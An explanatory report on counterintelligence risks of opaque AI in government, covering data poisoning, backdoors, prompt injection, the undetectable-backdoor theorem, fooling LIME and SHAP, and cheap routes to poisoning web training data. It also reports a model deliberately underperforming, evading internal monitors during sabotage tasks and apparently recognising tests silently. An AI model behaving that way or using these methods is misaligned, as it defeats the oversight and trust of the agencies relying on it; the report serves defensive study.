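# Counterintelligence Risks of Opaque AI Systems in Government

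## What makes an opaque AI system a counterintelligence problem?

Counterintelligence is the work of finding out what foreign intelligence services are doing and stopping it, guarding against it or exploiting it. For most of its history it has dealt with people: officers of hostile services, the agents they recruit and the insiders who pass secrets to them. Government agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) for some of their reading, sorting and drafting, and many of these systems are opaque. An AI system is opaque, or a "black box", if its users cannot determine from its internals why it gave an output or what it would do with an untested input.

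A foreign service may want to corrupt an opaque AI system before an agency receives it, deceive it while it is in use, or learn secrets from it. Before computers, spies did similar things by recruiting clerks, forging documents and stealing files. Opacity helps the attacker avoid detection. If an agency cannot explain the ordinary outputs of a sound system, it will struggle to tell whether an odd output means the system has been corrupted.

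### The legal definition

The standard American definition of counterintelligence is in Executive Order 12333, which governs the work of the US intelligence agencies. President Reagan signed the order in 1981, and the definition took its present wording in 2008, according to Patrick Henry College's *The Neglected Element*. Section 3.5(a), in the Department of Defense's text of *Executive Order 12333*, defines counterintelligence as the collection of information, and any action taken, to "identify, deceive, exploit, disrupt, or protect against" sabotage, assassinations, espionage and other intelligence activities carried out for a foreign power, organisation or person, or for the agents of one. The definition also covers international terrorist organisations and their activities.

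Counterintelligence includes both learning about a hostile service and acting against it, and the action need not be defensive. The terms "deceive" and "exploit" allow an agency that discovers a leak to leave it open and feed false material through it. Jim Baker, a former general counsel of the FBI, lists further tools in *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), including double agents, expelling diplomats, public exposure and warning the people a service is targeting. He adds that officials can succeed without prosecuting anyone.

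The phrase "other intelligence activities" matters a good deal for AI. Espionage covers stealing secrets from a system, and sabotage covers making it fail, but an intelligence service that nudges an agency's system towards a false conclusion may do neither. Baker explains the phrase as covering secret influence and disinformation as well as sabotage, and quietly steering a system's output fits most naturally under that phrase.

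### Why weights do not read like code

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are very long calculations. Text, an image or a sensor reading enters as a list of numbers. The model multiplies and adds these using other numbers, called weights, then repeats similar arithmetic on the results through many layers. In a language model, the last layer gives a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

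Training sets the weights, which usually start out random. A training program feeds in an example, compares the model's output with the right answer and computes a number, the loss *L*, that measures the error. For each weight *w* it works out how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and then shifts the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new *w* = *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

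Here *η* sets the step size. After a very large number of steps, the model does well on material like its training data. No engineer has chosen the individual weights or recorded what each is for. Developers usually then train a language model further on sample dialogues and people's ratings of its answers so that it follows instructions.

An ordinary program might sort diplomatic cables by urgency. If a disloyal programmer has added a rule that marks every cable from one embassy as routine, a reviewer can find the line of code and see what it does. A trained model can contain the same rule without a line of code that states it. The rule would be spread across many weights that also serve other purposes, and its effect would appear only when the model processed a cable from that embassy.

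An AI model's size can make it opaque. A model that scores a cable as 0.7 times the number of alarming words plus 0.1 times the number of addressees has only two weights and is as easy to read as code. A large language model has billions of weights, and the effect of each depends on the others and on the input. Someone who has every weight can rerun the calculation exactly and still be unable to predict which inputs lead to which outputs. Tests help, but they cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

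The contrast between conventional software and AI models is not absolute, since programmers can hide malicious code from reviewers and researchers have made some progress in interpreting models' internal workings. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, describes a method from the AI company Anthropic that renders a model's internal activity as text, and calls the result a partial translation. Many agencies, however, have less access to models than these researchers do. Companies that sell the use of a model over a network commonly keep its weights and training data private, so customers see only inputs and outputs.

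### The attacks in outline

Anyone who can alter a model's training data can influence its behaviour. Deliberately corrupting that data is called data poisoning. A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input, the trigger, appears. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data or by altering the model's weights. A translation model with a backdoor might translate every intercepted message accurately except those that mention a certain nickname, and an agency that did not know the nickname would be unlikely to test for it.

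Other attacks change a model's input and leave the model itself unaltered. An adversarial example is an input altered so that an otherwise sound model produces the wrong output. For example, a pattern on the roof of a missile carrier could lead an image classifier to label it a bus. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. This is possible because the model receives the user's request and the documents as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them.

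Extraction of secrets means using access to a system to obtain what it should not disclose, whether passages it memorised in training, documents it can fetch, or the weights themselves. The secret need not exist in any document beforehand. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom imagines a system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployments, each properly protected. If asked which units will struggle over the next 60 days, the system could combine the four into an assessment of military weakness. Lee sells security products and his example is hypothetical, but organisations buy these systems to make this kind of inference.

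### What agencies now entrust to AI

The clearest public statement about AI in intelligence analysis came from Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, in Washington on April 9, 2026. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that he said the agency would put AI "coworkers" into its analytic platforms. He said they would "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards" and flag trends for analysts to review, but would not do the analysts' thinking. Key judgments are the conclusions at the start of an intelligence assessment, and often the part that a busy official reads. Ellis said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year. He expected that within a decade officers would manage teams of AI agents, which are models with tools and permission to carry out steps by themselves.

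Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report with no human involvement, whereas Defense One says only that AI generated it, so a person may have chosen the sources or checked the text. The more cautious account is safer to rely on. Semafor adds that the coworkers are due on all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years.

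The CIA's director has since confirmed the general direction. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, John Ratcliffe (2026) spoke of "our widespread adoption of AI" and argued that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach, because none exists. He also said that buying technology used to take the CIA as long as 24 months, plus at least nine more for a security assessment, and that the agency now aims to complete most acquisitions within six months. He said people would still make the final decisions, since in his view good intelligence always requires human judgement.

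The Pentagon's system is less sensitive and far larger. On December 9, 2025, the War Department (2025), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, launched GenAI.mil, a platform that put a version of Google's Gemini model on the desktops of its civilian, contract and military staff. The department certified the platform's tools for controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but is still restricted by the government. Axios' *U.S. military to use Google Gemini for new AI platform* (2025) reports that Google named personnel onboarding, administrative tasks and contract workflows as uses. Versions of ChatGPT and Grok followed at the end of August 2026. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* quotes Secretary Pete Hegseth's launch message, which told the workforce that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day".

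The number of people who obeyed is a little uncertain. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* gives 1.7 million users in the nine months after the launch, out of more than three million personnel. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a higher figure for a single week only a few weeks later. The lower number may have been out of date, because Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, had already given it at the end of June. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) records that statement, along with a count of more than 100,000 custom AI agents and a plan to take the platform to higher classification levels. User counts measure how many people use the platform, but give little indication of how much anyone relies on its answers.

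GenAI.mil uses retrieval, in which a system fetches documents and gives them to a model as the basis of its answer, and it also checks its outputs against Google Search. The War Department presents this as a safeguard against invented answers, and it may be one. But this design is also a counterintelligence concern, because it lets text from the open web, which anyone can write, into the material a military assistant uses to compose its replies. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some service members have complained that search results, included by default, could corrupt the platform's data. Their complaint is not based on a reported attack.

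On the first day, staff learned of the launch from a pop-up on their screens, and at least one senior army official and others in the same office wondered whether a hacker had put it there, according to Fortune (2026), citing earlier reporting by DefenseScoop.

An executive order of September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their communications, as ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* explains. The newer term in a government document therefore does not necessarily refer to a new kind of system.

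### From Baker's essays to the manipulated system

Between August and October 2018, Baker published four essays on the website Lawfare that were an early public treatment of AI as a matter for counterintelligence as well as for engineers. The first essay sets out the definition of counterintelligence in Executive Order 12333 and describes black-box systems as those "we can't understand". Baker also wrote there that, from the spy's point of view, it is best if the victim never knows that anything was stolen or corrupted. Baker did not connect this point with opacity, but it explains why opacity matters. An opaque system already gives a spy much of that concealment, because owners who cannot account for its behaviour may not notice theft or tampering.

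Baker promised to say more in later essays about his counterintelligence concerns over black-box AI. In the September essay, *Artificial Intelligence*, Baker (2018) discussed protecting AI assets, meaning algorithms, data, hardware and the experts who build them, mainly from theft. One sentence near the end warns that adversaries may also try to corrupt these assets surreptitiously, for example by "compromising the data used to teach the AI". This describes data poisoning, but Baker did not develop the point. In the next essay, *Counterintelligence Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Baker (2018) considered how hostile states could use their own AI and stolen data to understand, predict and manipulate the American population.

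Baker (2018) returned to black boxes in the October essay that closes *Artificial Intelligence*, but most of the essay is about "junk AI", his term for products that do not deliver what their sellers promise. An agency that buys them wastes money, may pursue innocent people while missing real threats, and may have to defend the purchase in court. Baker wanted buyers to ask what data the developer had used and how the system would work in the field. Those questions would also help against tampering, but he meant them to expose salesmanship and bias. In the rest of the essay, he predicted that hostile states would use systems nobody could explain as long as they liked the results. He thought democracies might be unable to avoid doing the same, above all in defence, intelligence and cybersecurity.

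That forecast has held up. The CIA and the Pentagon have both adopted commercial language models, and Ratcliffe justifies the pace by citing competition with adversaries, much as Baker expected. The essays mostly did not address what a foreign intelligence service might do to an opaque system that an agency itself had bought.

Brian Drake's *Protecting American Investments in AI* (2022) argued that Russia and China would probably target the AI used by US intelligence agencies, and that American counterintelligence, which he called mostly reactive and under-resourced, was not ready. He also argued that an attacker who distorts a system's results gains if the agency believes them, but also if the agency notices, since a responsible organisation would then suspend a program that had otherwise worked well. In his account, poisoned training data is especially hard to spot because neither engineers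 nor users see anything until large anomalies appear. Corruption of a live data source is hard to diagnose without a verified, unaltered copy of the original.

Drake also suggested that a service might hold off on using its tools while the agency's confidence in the system grew. If so, a long record of good performance would be weaker evidence of safety than it looks. These arguments rest on what capable services would want to do, and Drake cites no case in which one had done it to an intelligence agency's model. In 2026, Graves went further and argued that a model in an analyst's workflow resembles a trusted insider whether or not a foreign power is behind it.

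### Four failures that can look alike

Some AI failures are not counterintelligence problems. Graves classifies an invented answer as an accuracy problem, a failed benchmark as a performance problem, and an exposed software flaw as a cybersecurity problem.

The assistant might give a wrong answer, such as a submarine launch date that appears in none of its documents. Language models make such errors without any help from an enemy. It might get a poor test score because it handles its vendor's tidy sample files but does poorly on the agency's untidy ones, which is Baker's illustration of junk AI. In a network breach, criminals might get in through an unpatched server, copy the assistant's files and demand a ransom. A foreign service could instead manipulate the assistant by learning which trade publications it retrieves and placing articles in them that describe naval work at one yard as civilian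 repairs. The assistant would then summarise its sources accurately and could pass every test, and no one would have entered the network, but the agency would underestimate a fleet.

Only the manipulation is necessarily a counterintelligence matter, because section 3.5(a) defines counterintelligence by who acts and for whom. The invented date and the low score involve no hostile actor. The breach does, but the word "breach" describes how the intruder got in, not whom the intruder worked for. A breach can therefore also be a counterintelligence matter. The theft of the US government's files on security clearance holders from the Office of Personnel Management was plainly a cybersecurity failure. Baker, whose own records were among those stolen, declined to attribute the theft, but if a foreign service was responsible, it was also espionage.

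Graves treats an AI system as a counterintelligence problem if it has trusted access, some discretion and enough influence to shape what an institution believes, while its own process is hard to inspect. She does not require a foreign sponsor. Her test is a reasonable guide to which systems deserve watching, but it is broader than the law. Under the executive order, a fault that arises from a model's training alone is a technical problem unless a foreign power deliberately caused it or finds and exploits it.

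The definition depends on a fact that the output does not reveal. An analyst who notices that the assistant has understated the work at a shipyard cannot tell from the output whether the model made a mistake, the product was poor, an intruder altered a file or a foreign service planted the articles. Investigators can look into a human suspect's money, contacts and motive, and they can search ordinary software for the line of code responsible, but they can do neither with an opaque model. If the agency treats each error as hostile, it will assign scarce investigators to ordinary faults, and Baker warns that adversaries are glad to see their opponents waste effort. If it attributes each error to the known unreliability of AI, a foreign service can hide its work among the expected mistakes.

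## What does opacity stop an agency from checking?

An agency that suspects tampering with its shipyard assistant would want to read the model, trace its training and get a second opinion from outside experts. But nobody can read the weights, the vendor may keep its data and methods secret, and government classification prevents most outside experts from examining the system.

### Weights, vendors and classification

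Unreadable weights are the hardest obstacle because neither the agency nor the vendor can choose to make them readable. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Long-Term Risks of AI Operationalization*, Bailey (2023) compares a human driver with a self-driving car when a child runs into the road. The driver can tell a jury why they did or didn't swerve, but nobody can find such reasons in the car's parameters.

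Vendor secrecy comes from contracts and commercial interests. A vendor can usually find out which data it collected, who labelled it and which earlier model it started from, but its customers often cannot. *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) reviews a book by University of Virginia law professor Ashley Deeks and quotes her warning that technology companies "could be careless or untruthful about the training data they use". Deeks adds that they may resist sharing their data or algorithms with the government. An agency can negotiate for the vendor's records, if they exist and are accurate.

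Classification hides how the government uses a system. Independent researchers who test commercial chatbots and publish their flaws cannot examine a version that runs on a classified network. The vendor's engineers may lack the clearance to see the document that made their model fail. Secrecy also benefits the agency by making it harder for a foreign intelligence service to learn which model the agency uses and what that model reads.

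Vendor secrecy and classification can together leave no one with enough information to investigate. The agency has the suspicious output and the classified document behind it, while the vendor has the training records and the tools for examining the model. Graves argues that AI counterintelligence has to work across the agency's and the vendor's responsibilities.

### Deeks's double black box

Deeks calls the use of opaque AI inside secret government a "double black box". In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she argues that Congress, the courts, government lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers already struggle to check classified decisions. AI adds a second difficulty, because even the officials making those decisions cannot fully understand how the system reached its recommendation.

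Deeks's main concern is whether the government obeys the law and answers for its mistakes. *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from her book, describes an agency lawyer trying to establish whether a model's training data included material that the government had collected without a required warrant. Tracing the data is hard if government scientists trained the model and harder if a contractor did. Deeks also describes a "double unaccountability" problem. Outsiders often cannot tell whether the CIA or the Defense Department carried out a particular drone strike, and if an algorithm contributed to an error, the people who built, trained and sold it might also be responsible.

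The obstacles to democratic oversight that Deeks describes would also hamper a search for foreign manipulation. An investigator could trace poisoned data with the same records a lawyer would use to trace unlawfully collected data. Confusion about responsibility also helps a foreign service, because the vendor, its subcontractor and the agency can each assume that the fault began with one of the others. Patel notes that Congress may not know whether officials used AI to produce a key intelligence report. If the agency has kept no record of that use, it cannot find the affected reports after it discovers a compromise.

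The remedies differ more than the obstacles do. Deeks proposes a law on high-risk national security AI, regular reports to Congress and a review process across agencies. Overseers would then learn more of what the agency knows, but the agency itself does not know about a backdoor. The measures could still help indirectly. Deeks observes that secrecy reduces the number of people who examine a policy and encourages groupthink. If more people were informed, more of them might notice that the assistant's reports on one shipyard look odd.

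### What testing can establish

An agency that cannot read a model can still run it. Suppose it tests the model on *n* inputs drawn at random from its ordinary work and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that gives this result a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

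If the model sorts 3,000 randomly chosen cables without a mistake, the agency can be 95% confident that the model missorts fewer than about one in 1,000. This is useful assurance against ordinary error, as long as future cables resemble the ones in the test.

Testing a model on random inputs gives poor assurance against an enemy, who does not choose inputs at random. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank checks the model on a random sample of applications and finds it accurate. Such checks miss bad behaviour on rare inputs, so the company could build in a secret rule and sell applicants a small change to the last digits of the loan amount that guarantees approval.

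The odds of finding such a rule by chance are very small. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible three-token triggers is

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

A million random three-token tests would have a 10⁶ ÷ (1.25 × 10¹⁴) chance of hitting a given trigger, or about 8 in a billion. Longer test inputs improve the odds, because a random text of 1,000 tokens contains 998 overlapping three-token sequences. A million such texts would still have only about an 8 in a million chance of including the trigger, and an attacker who added a fourth token would cut that chance by a factor of 50,000.

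If the model passes a million tests on random inputs, the agency can correctly put its failure rate on such inputs below about 3 in a million, but someone who knows the trigger can still make it fail every time.

Testers can improve on the odds above by concentrating on likely triggers, such as the names of ships and officials. If they have the weights, they can also use them to search for inputs with unusually strong effects, as backdoor scanners developed under the US government's TrojAI programme do. However, a cryptographic result from 2022 limits how much assurance any search can provide.

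### The undetectable-backdoor theorem

Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir asked whether a dishonest trainer could plant a backdoor that no practical inspection would find. They compared an honest training procedure with a dishonest one that produces a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and a secret key. Anyone with the key can reverse the classifier's answer on any input by changing that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the dishonest classifier from an honest one appreciably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Trying every possible key might succeed, but would take far too long.

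Their broader theorem concerns an inspector who can only submit inputs and read outputs, like most customers who use a commercial model over a network. It covers classifiers produced by any training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography also assumes they exist.

The construction relies on digital signatures, which are strings of numbers that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but anyone can check with a public key. The dishonest trainer adds a routine that treats one part of every input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the routine overrides the classifier's answer; otherwise the classifier behaves as before. An inspector would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the honest and dishonest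 versions differ. An inspector who could read the code still couldn't find such an input, but might notice the signature-checking routine and ask what it was for.

The other theorem is stronger and much narrower. It gives the inspector every weight and all the training data, and still the inspector cannot detect the backdoor. The proof covers networks with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer between input and output. The main case is a method called random Fourier features, which fills the first layer with random numbers and trains only the output weights *wᵢ*:

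*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ*)) )

Here *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the random numbers. The dishonest trainer draws them from a distribution that looks like ordinary noise but contains a hidden regularity along one secret direction. Adding the key to *x* shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of each cosine, and so of the sum and the classifier's answer. For an inspector, recognising the doctored numbers would be at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of those problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another kind of one-layer network, assuming that nobody can efficiently solve sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern confined to a few of many noisy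 variables.

In these constructions, the trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the client's own data and tampers only with the random numbers. An agency could therefore supply the training data, verify every step of the computation and still receive a backdoored model, unless it also controlled or checked where the random numbers came from.

The proof shows that such backdoors are possible but includes no case of anyone planting one. It covers classifiers, which are far simpler than a language model that drafts intelligence reports. The attacker also adds the same secret direction, the key, to every input, so an investigator who obtained one altered input and its original could recover the key by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out another weakness: in the random Fourier construction,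 someone without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the key provides.

Later work has brought the result closer to practical systems. Bogdanov and colleagues plant backdoors in networks with many layers, and even unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the backdoored networks from honest ones. Their proof requires, among other restrictions, a first layer of random numbers that training never changes. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) attacks standard image classifiers that someone else has already trained. The triggers worked more than 93% of the time on a common set of test images, and three existing detectors, tested across several image sets, did little better than guessing. The attack reduced the models' accuracy by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points. The proof compares the backdoored model with a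 copy of the original that has random noise added, so an agency with a trusted copy of the original itself could still see that the two files differed.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes a way to plant a backdoor in a language model using a technique that scrambles programs beyond comprehension. Bogdanov and colleagues consider that technique far from practical.

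The theorem also does not protect an ordinary attacker who can add bad examples to the training data but does not control the training. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that data poisoning would probably leave detectable traces. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit for attackers who act only through the labels on poisoned examples. Such an attacker cannot plant a secret rule that is too hard for the defender to learn, because a defender with as many correctly labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule.

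Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. With a simple secret rule, the attacker's model distinguished triggers from harmless inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender reconstructed the rule with 85% to 93% accuracy. With a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both were about 50% accurate, which is chance. Kaneko acknowledges that the result depends on the defender already having examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. An agency that does not suspect a backdoor has no such examples, and the weights alone do not provide them.

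The theorem's importance to an agency therefore depends on which attacker it fears. A foreign service that plants false articles on the web is an ordinary attacker, and inspecting the model may detect its tampering. A service that recruits an engineer at the vendor, or secretly controls a company that supplies finished models, is closer to the dishonest trainer. Against that attacker, examining the delivered model cannot replace knowing who trained it and how.

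### Do explanations restore control?

Several methods are designed to explain a model's answer without making its weights readable. LIME and SHAP, two popular early ones, work without examining the model's internals. They alter an input many times, record how the output changes, and estimate which features mattered most.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a dishonest developer could defeat both methods. Both test a model on altered inputs, which tend to look unlike real data, so a developer can build a model that treats them differently. The researchers built classifiers that discriminated by race on realistic records but applied a harmless rule to the artificial ones. The explanations then pointed to harmless features because they reflected the classifiers' behaviour on the artificial records.

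Many language models now write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and a person or another model can check these for signs of trouble. The check is useful only if the steps reflect the process that produces the answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, says that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. In some tests, Astra deliberately did badly without being caught, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

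OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid coded reasoning inside innocent text. It also stresses that most of the worrying results come from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. That qualification is more reassuring about unprompted misbehavior than about counterintelligence, because a foreign service that gained control of a model through a backdoor or hidden instructions could also tell it to avoid detection. OpenAI reports that Astra resists prompt injection much better than its predecessor, which would make it harder to control through hidden instructions.

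Future model designs may further reduce the value of written reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run data through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation before the model writes anything. The safety experts it cites were less worried about the effect on Astra than about other companies following its example and extending the technique until models' reasoning steps became completely opaque. OpenAI concludes from its findings that audits need to go beyond the chain of thought.

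Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, are an attempt at such an audit. While a language model processes text, each layer passes lists of numbers, called activations, to the next. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes using two modified copies of a model to turn activations into sentences. One copy, the verbaliser, writes a description of an activation. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the original numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, on the theory that a description must contain much of an activation's information if the activation can be rebuilt from it.

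Anthropic tested NLAs in an auditing game. It trained a small model to have a hidden motivation that produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, then asked an automated auditor to identify the motivation. With NLAs but no access to the training data responsible, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without NLAs, even when it had other tools for examining the model's internals. The test was artificial, and the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts with NLAs.

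Anthropic also tested whether a model would take destructive actions while writing code. In 16% of cases, NLA descriptions suggested that the model had recognized the situation as a test, although it never wrote this down. The figure was below 1% for a sample of ordinary conversations. The 3/*n* bound assumes that a model treats test inputs and working inputs alike. If a model can tell them apart, a clean record in testing is weaker evidence of how it will behave at work.

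But the descriptions can be wrong. Anthropic reports that they sometimes mention details that were never in the text. Anyone can catch those errors by checking the original, but errors about the model's internal reasoning are much harder to catch. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training target causes this weakness, because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still give a false account of what it does.

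*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which a monitoring model compared the correct description of an activation with an alternative. The model preferred the correct description in all 320 comparisons where the alternative described a different activation. When the alternative was a fluent version of the correct description with one, two or four false claims, the model preferred the correct one only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An investigator could therefore be reading a description of the right activation and still believe a false claim in it.

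Later work has improved the method, but the problem remains. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that with standard training the descriptions became better at predicting a model's behaviour but added more unsupported details. Chen proposes a different training method to limit this. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by rewarding accurate ones near the end of training. But their changes did not help the descriptions show whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which natural language autoencoders did no better than the written transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

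Whether a model has a hidden trigger is that kind of question, because the agency wants to know what the model would do if one phrase appeared. A more basic limit is that NLAs translate activations, which exist only while the model processes input, so an analyst who never enters the trigger may have no trace of the backdoor to translate. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which vendors often withhold, and Anthropic says running it on every token of a long transcript takes too much compute. Anthropic reads the descriptions for recurring themes and looks for independent confirmation before fully trusting them. An agency could likewise treat them as leads.

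### Transparent systems and human officers

Opacity is not the only weakness, and readable systems have had backdoors too. In IEEE Spectrum's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm*, Vaikuntanathan recalls Dual_EC_DRBG, a widely used random-number generator that turned out to contain one, even though its design was a published standard that any cryptographer could study. An agency that replaced its AI with ordinary software would still have to worry about sabotage, but it could read the code.

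Greater openness can also help attackers. The attack by Choudhary and colleagues requires a copy of a model's weights because it writes the backdoor directly into them. A foreign intelligence service with the same model as its target can test other attacks in private until one works. These are good reasons for a vendor not to publish everything, but weaker reasons to withhold training records from cleared inspectors, who don't have to make them public.

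People are opaque too, and intelligence agencies have always had to trust them. Graves recalls that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed polygraph tests while living far beyond his visible means. Šekrst and Geld note that psychologists have found gaps between people's accounts of their thinking and the processes that govern it, so the reasons Bailey's driver can offer a jury may not be accurate. Graves argues that an AI system is easier to examine in some respects, because an agency can pause it, copy it, probe its weights and question it far more than any human officer would allow. She adds that an agency with this access will later find it hard to defend not using it.

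A model with a backdoor can also do more damage than a spy like Ames, who could betray only the information that reached him. Because models can be copied, a backdoor in one that serves a million desks is present at all of them.

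## How can an adversary corrupt a model before an agency receives it?

Many people and organizations handle a commercial language model before a government agency receives it. Developers first collect text, mostly from public web pages. In pre-training, they train the model to predict the next token in this text, which gives it its grammar, facts and general abilities. In post-training, they turn it into an assistant through fine-tuning (further training on a much smaller set of examples) and people's ratings of its answers. They then sell access over a network or release it as an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. A contractor may adapt the model again for an agency. The data, base models, software, contractors and hosts behind the finished system make up its supply chain.

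An outsider can interfere with the first stage of training by publishing text on the web, which anyone can do. To tamper with sample dialogues or ratings, an adversary needs a job with the developer or one of its labelling contractors, or influence over someone who has one. Altering the weights requires an insider, a break-in, or control of a site where customers download the model. Attacks that need less access usually give the attacker less control. For example, a foreign service that posts text on the web cannot choose which developers will use it or what training they will do afterwards.

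### How a model learns a backdoor

Suppose a foreign service wants an assistant to describe naval construction as civilian repairs whenever a report mentions a particular dry dock. It could write training examples in which the false description follows the dock's name. Pre-training treats whatever text comes next as the right answer, true or false, so each example shifts the weights slightly towards producing the false description after the name. Training as a whole reduces a sum:

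total loss = loss on clean examples + loss on poisoned examples

A model can reduce both terms by learning to give the false description when the trigger name appears and to behave normally otherwise. Clean examples seldom contain that name, so training on them does little to remove the backdoor. It also preserves the model's ordinary performance, so accuracy tests can miss the backdoor.

### Getting text into the training data

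The attacker first has to get the poisoned examples into a dataset that a developer will use. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways to do this.

The first attack exploits large image datasets that consist only of web addresses and captions. Each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years after the maintainers compiled the list. By then some domain names have expired, and whoever buys them decides what later users receive from those addresses. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets. The researchers bought some expired domains, served no images from them and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

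The researchers also tested whether changing so few images could corrupt a model. In a local copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. They kept the original captions because someone who bought the domains hosting the images could not change those. A model trained on the altered copy misclassified the image they had chosen in 60% of trials.

The second method uses Wikipedia, which appears in most training datasets for language models. Volunteers usually undo malicious edits within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. If an attacker edits a page just before the snapshot program copies it, the false text stays in that snapshot even after volunteers correct the live page. Carlini and colleagues found that the copying schedule is predictable and estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. Zhang, Rando and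 colleagues (2024) calculate in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that this would amount to up to 0.27% of one open developer's training data.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already bought domains to poison a dataset and found none. In the dataset for which they had all the original images, one domain fitted the pattern, but it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. Maintainers of six of the ten datasets they studied have since adopted a check that compares each downloaded file with a fingerprint of the original. This stops the domain attack, but it doesn't detect text that was already false when the maintainers first collected it.

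Public comment sections offer a broader route. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text posted there would reach a training dataset. They scanned about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In stored copies of those pages they replaced real comments with poisoned ones, then ran the copies through the extraction and filtering tools behind an open dataset. Extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still held one passed the filters:

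0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try posting on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the final dataset. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. They posted nothing on live sites, so their estimate leaves out any bot defences that are not visible in a stored page. Commercial developers may also filter more strictly.

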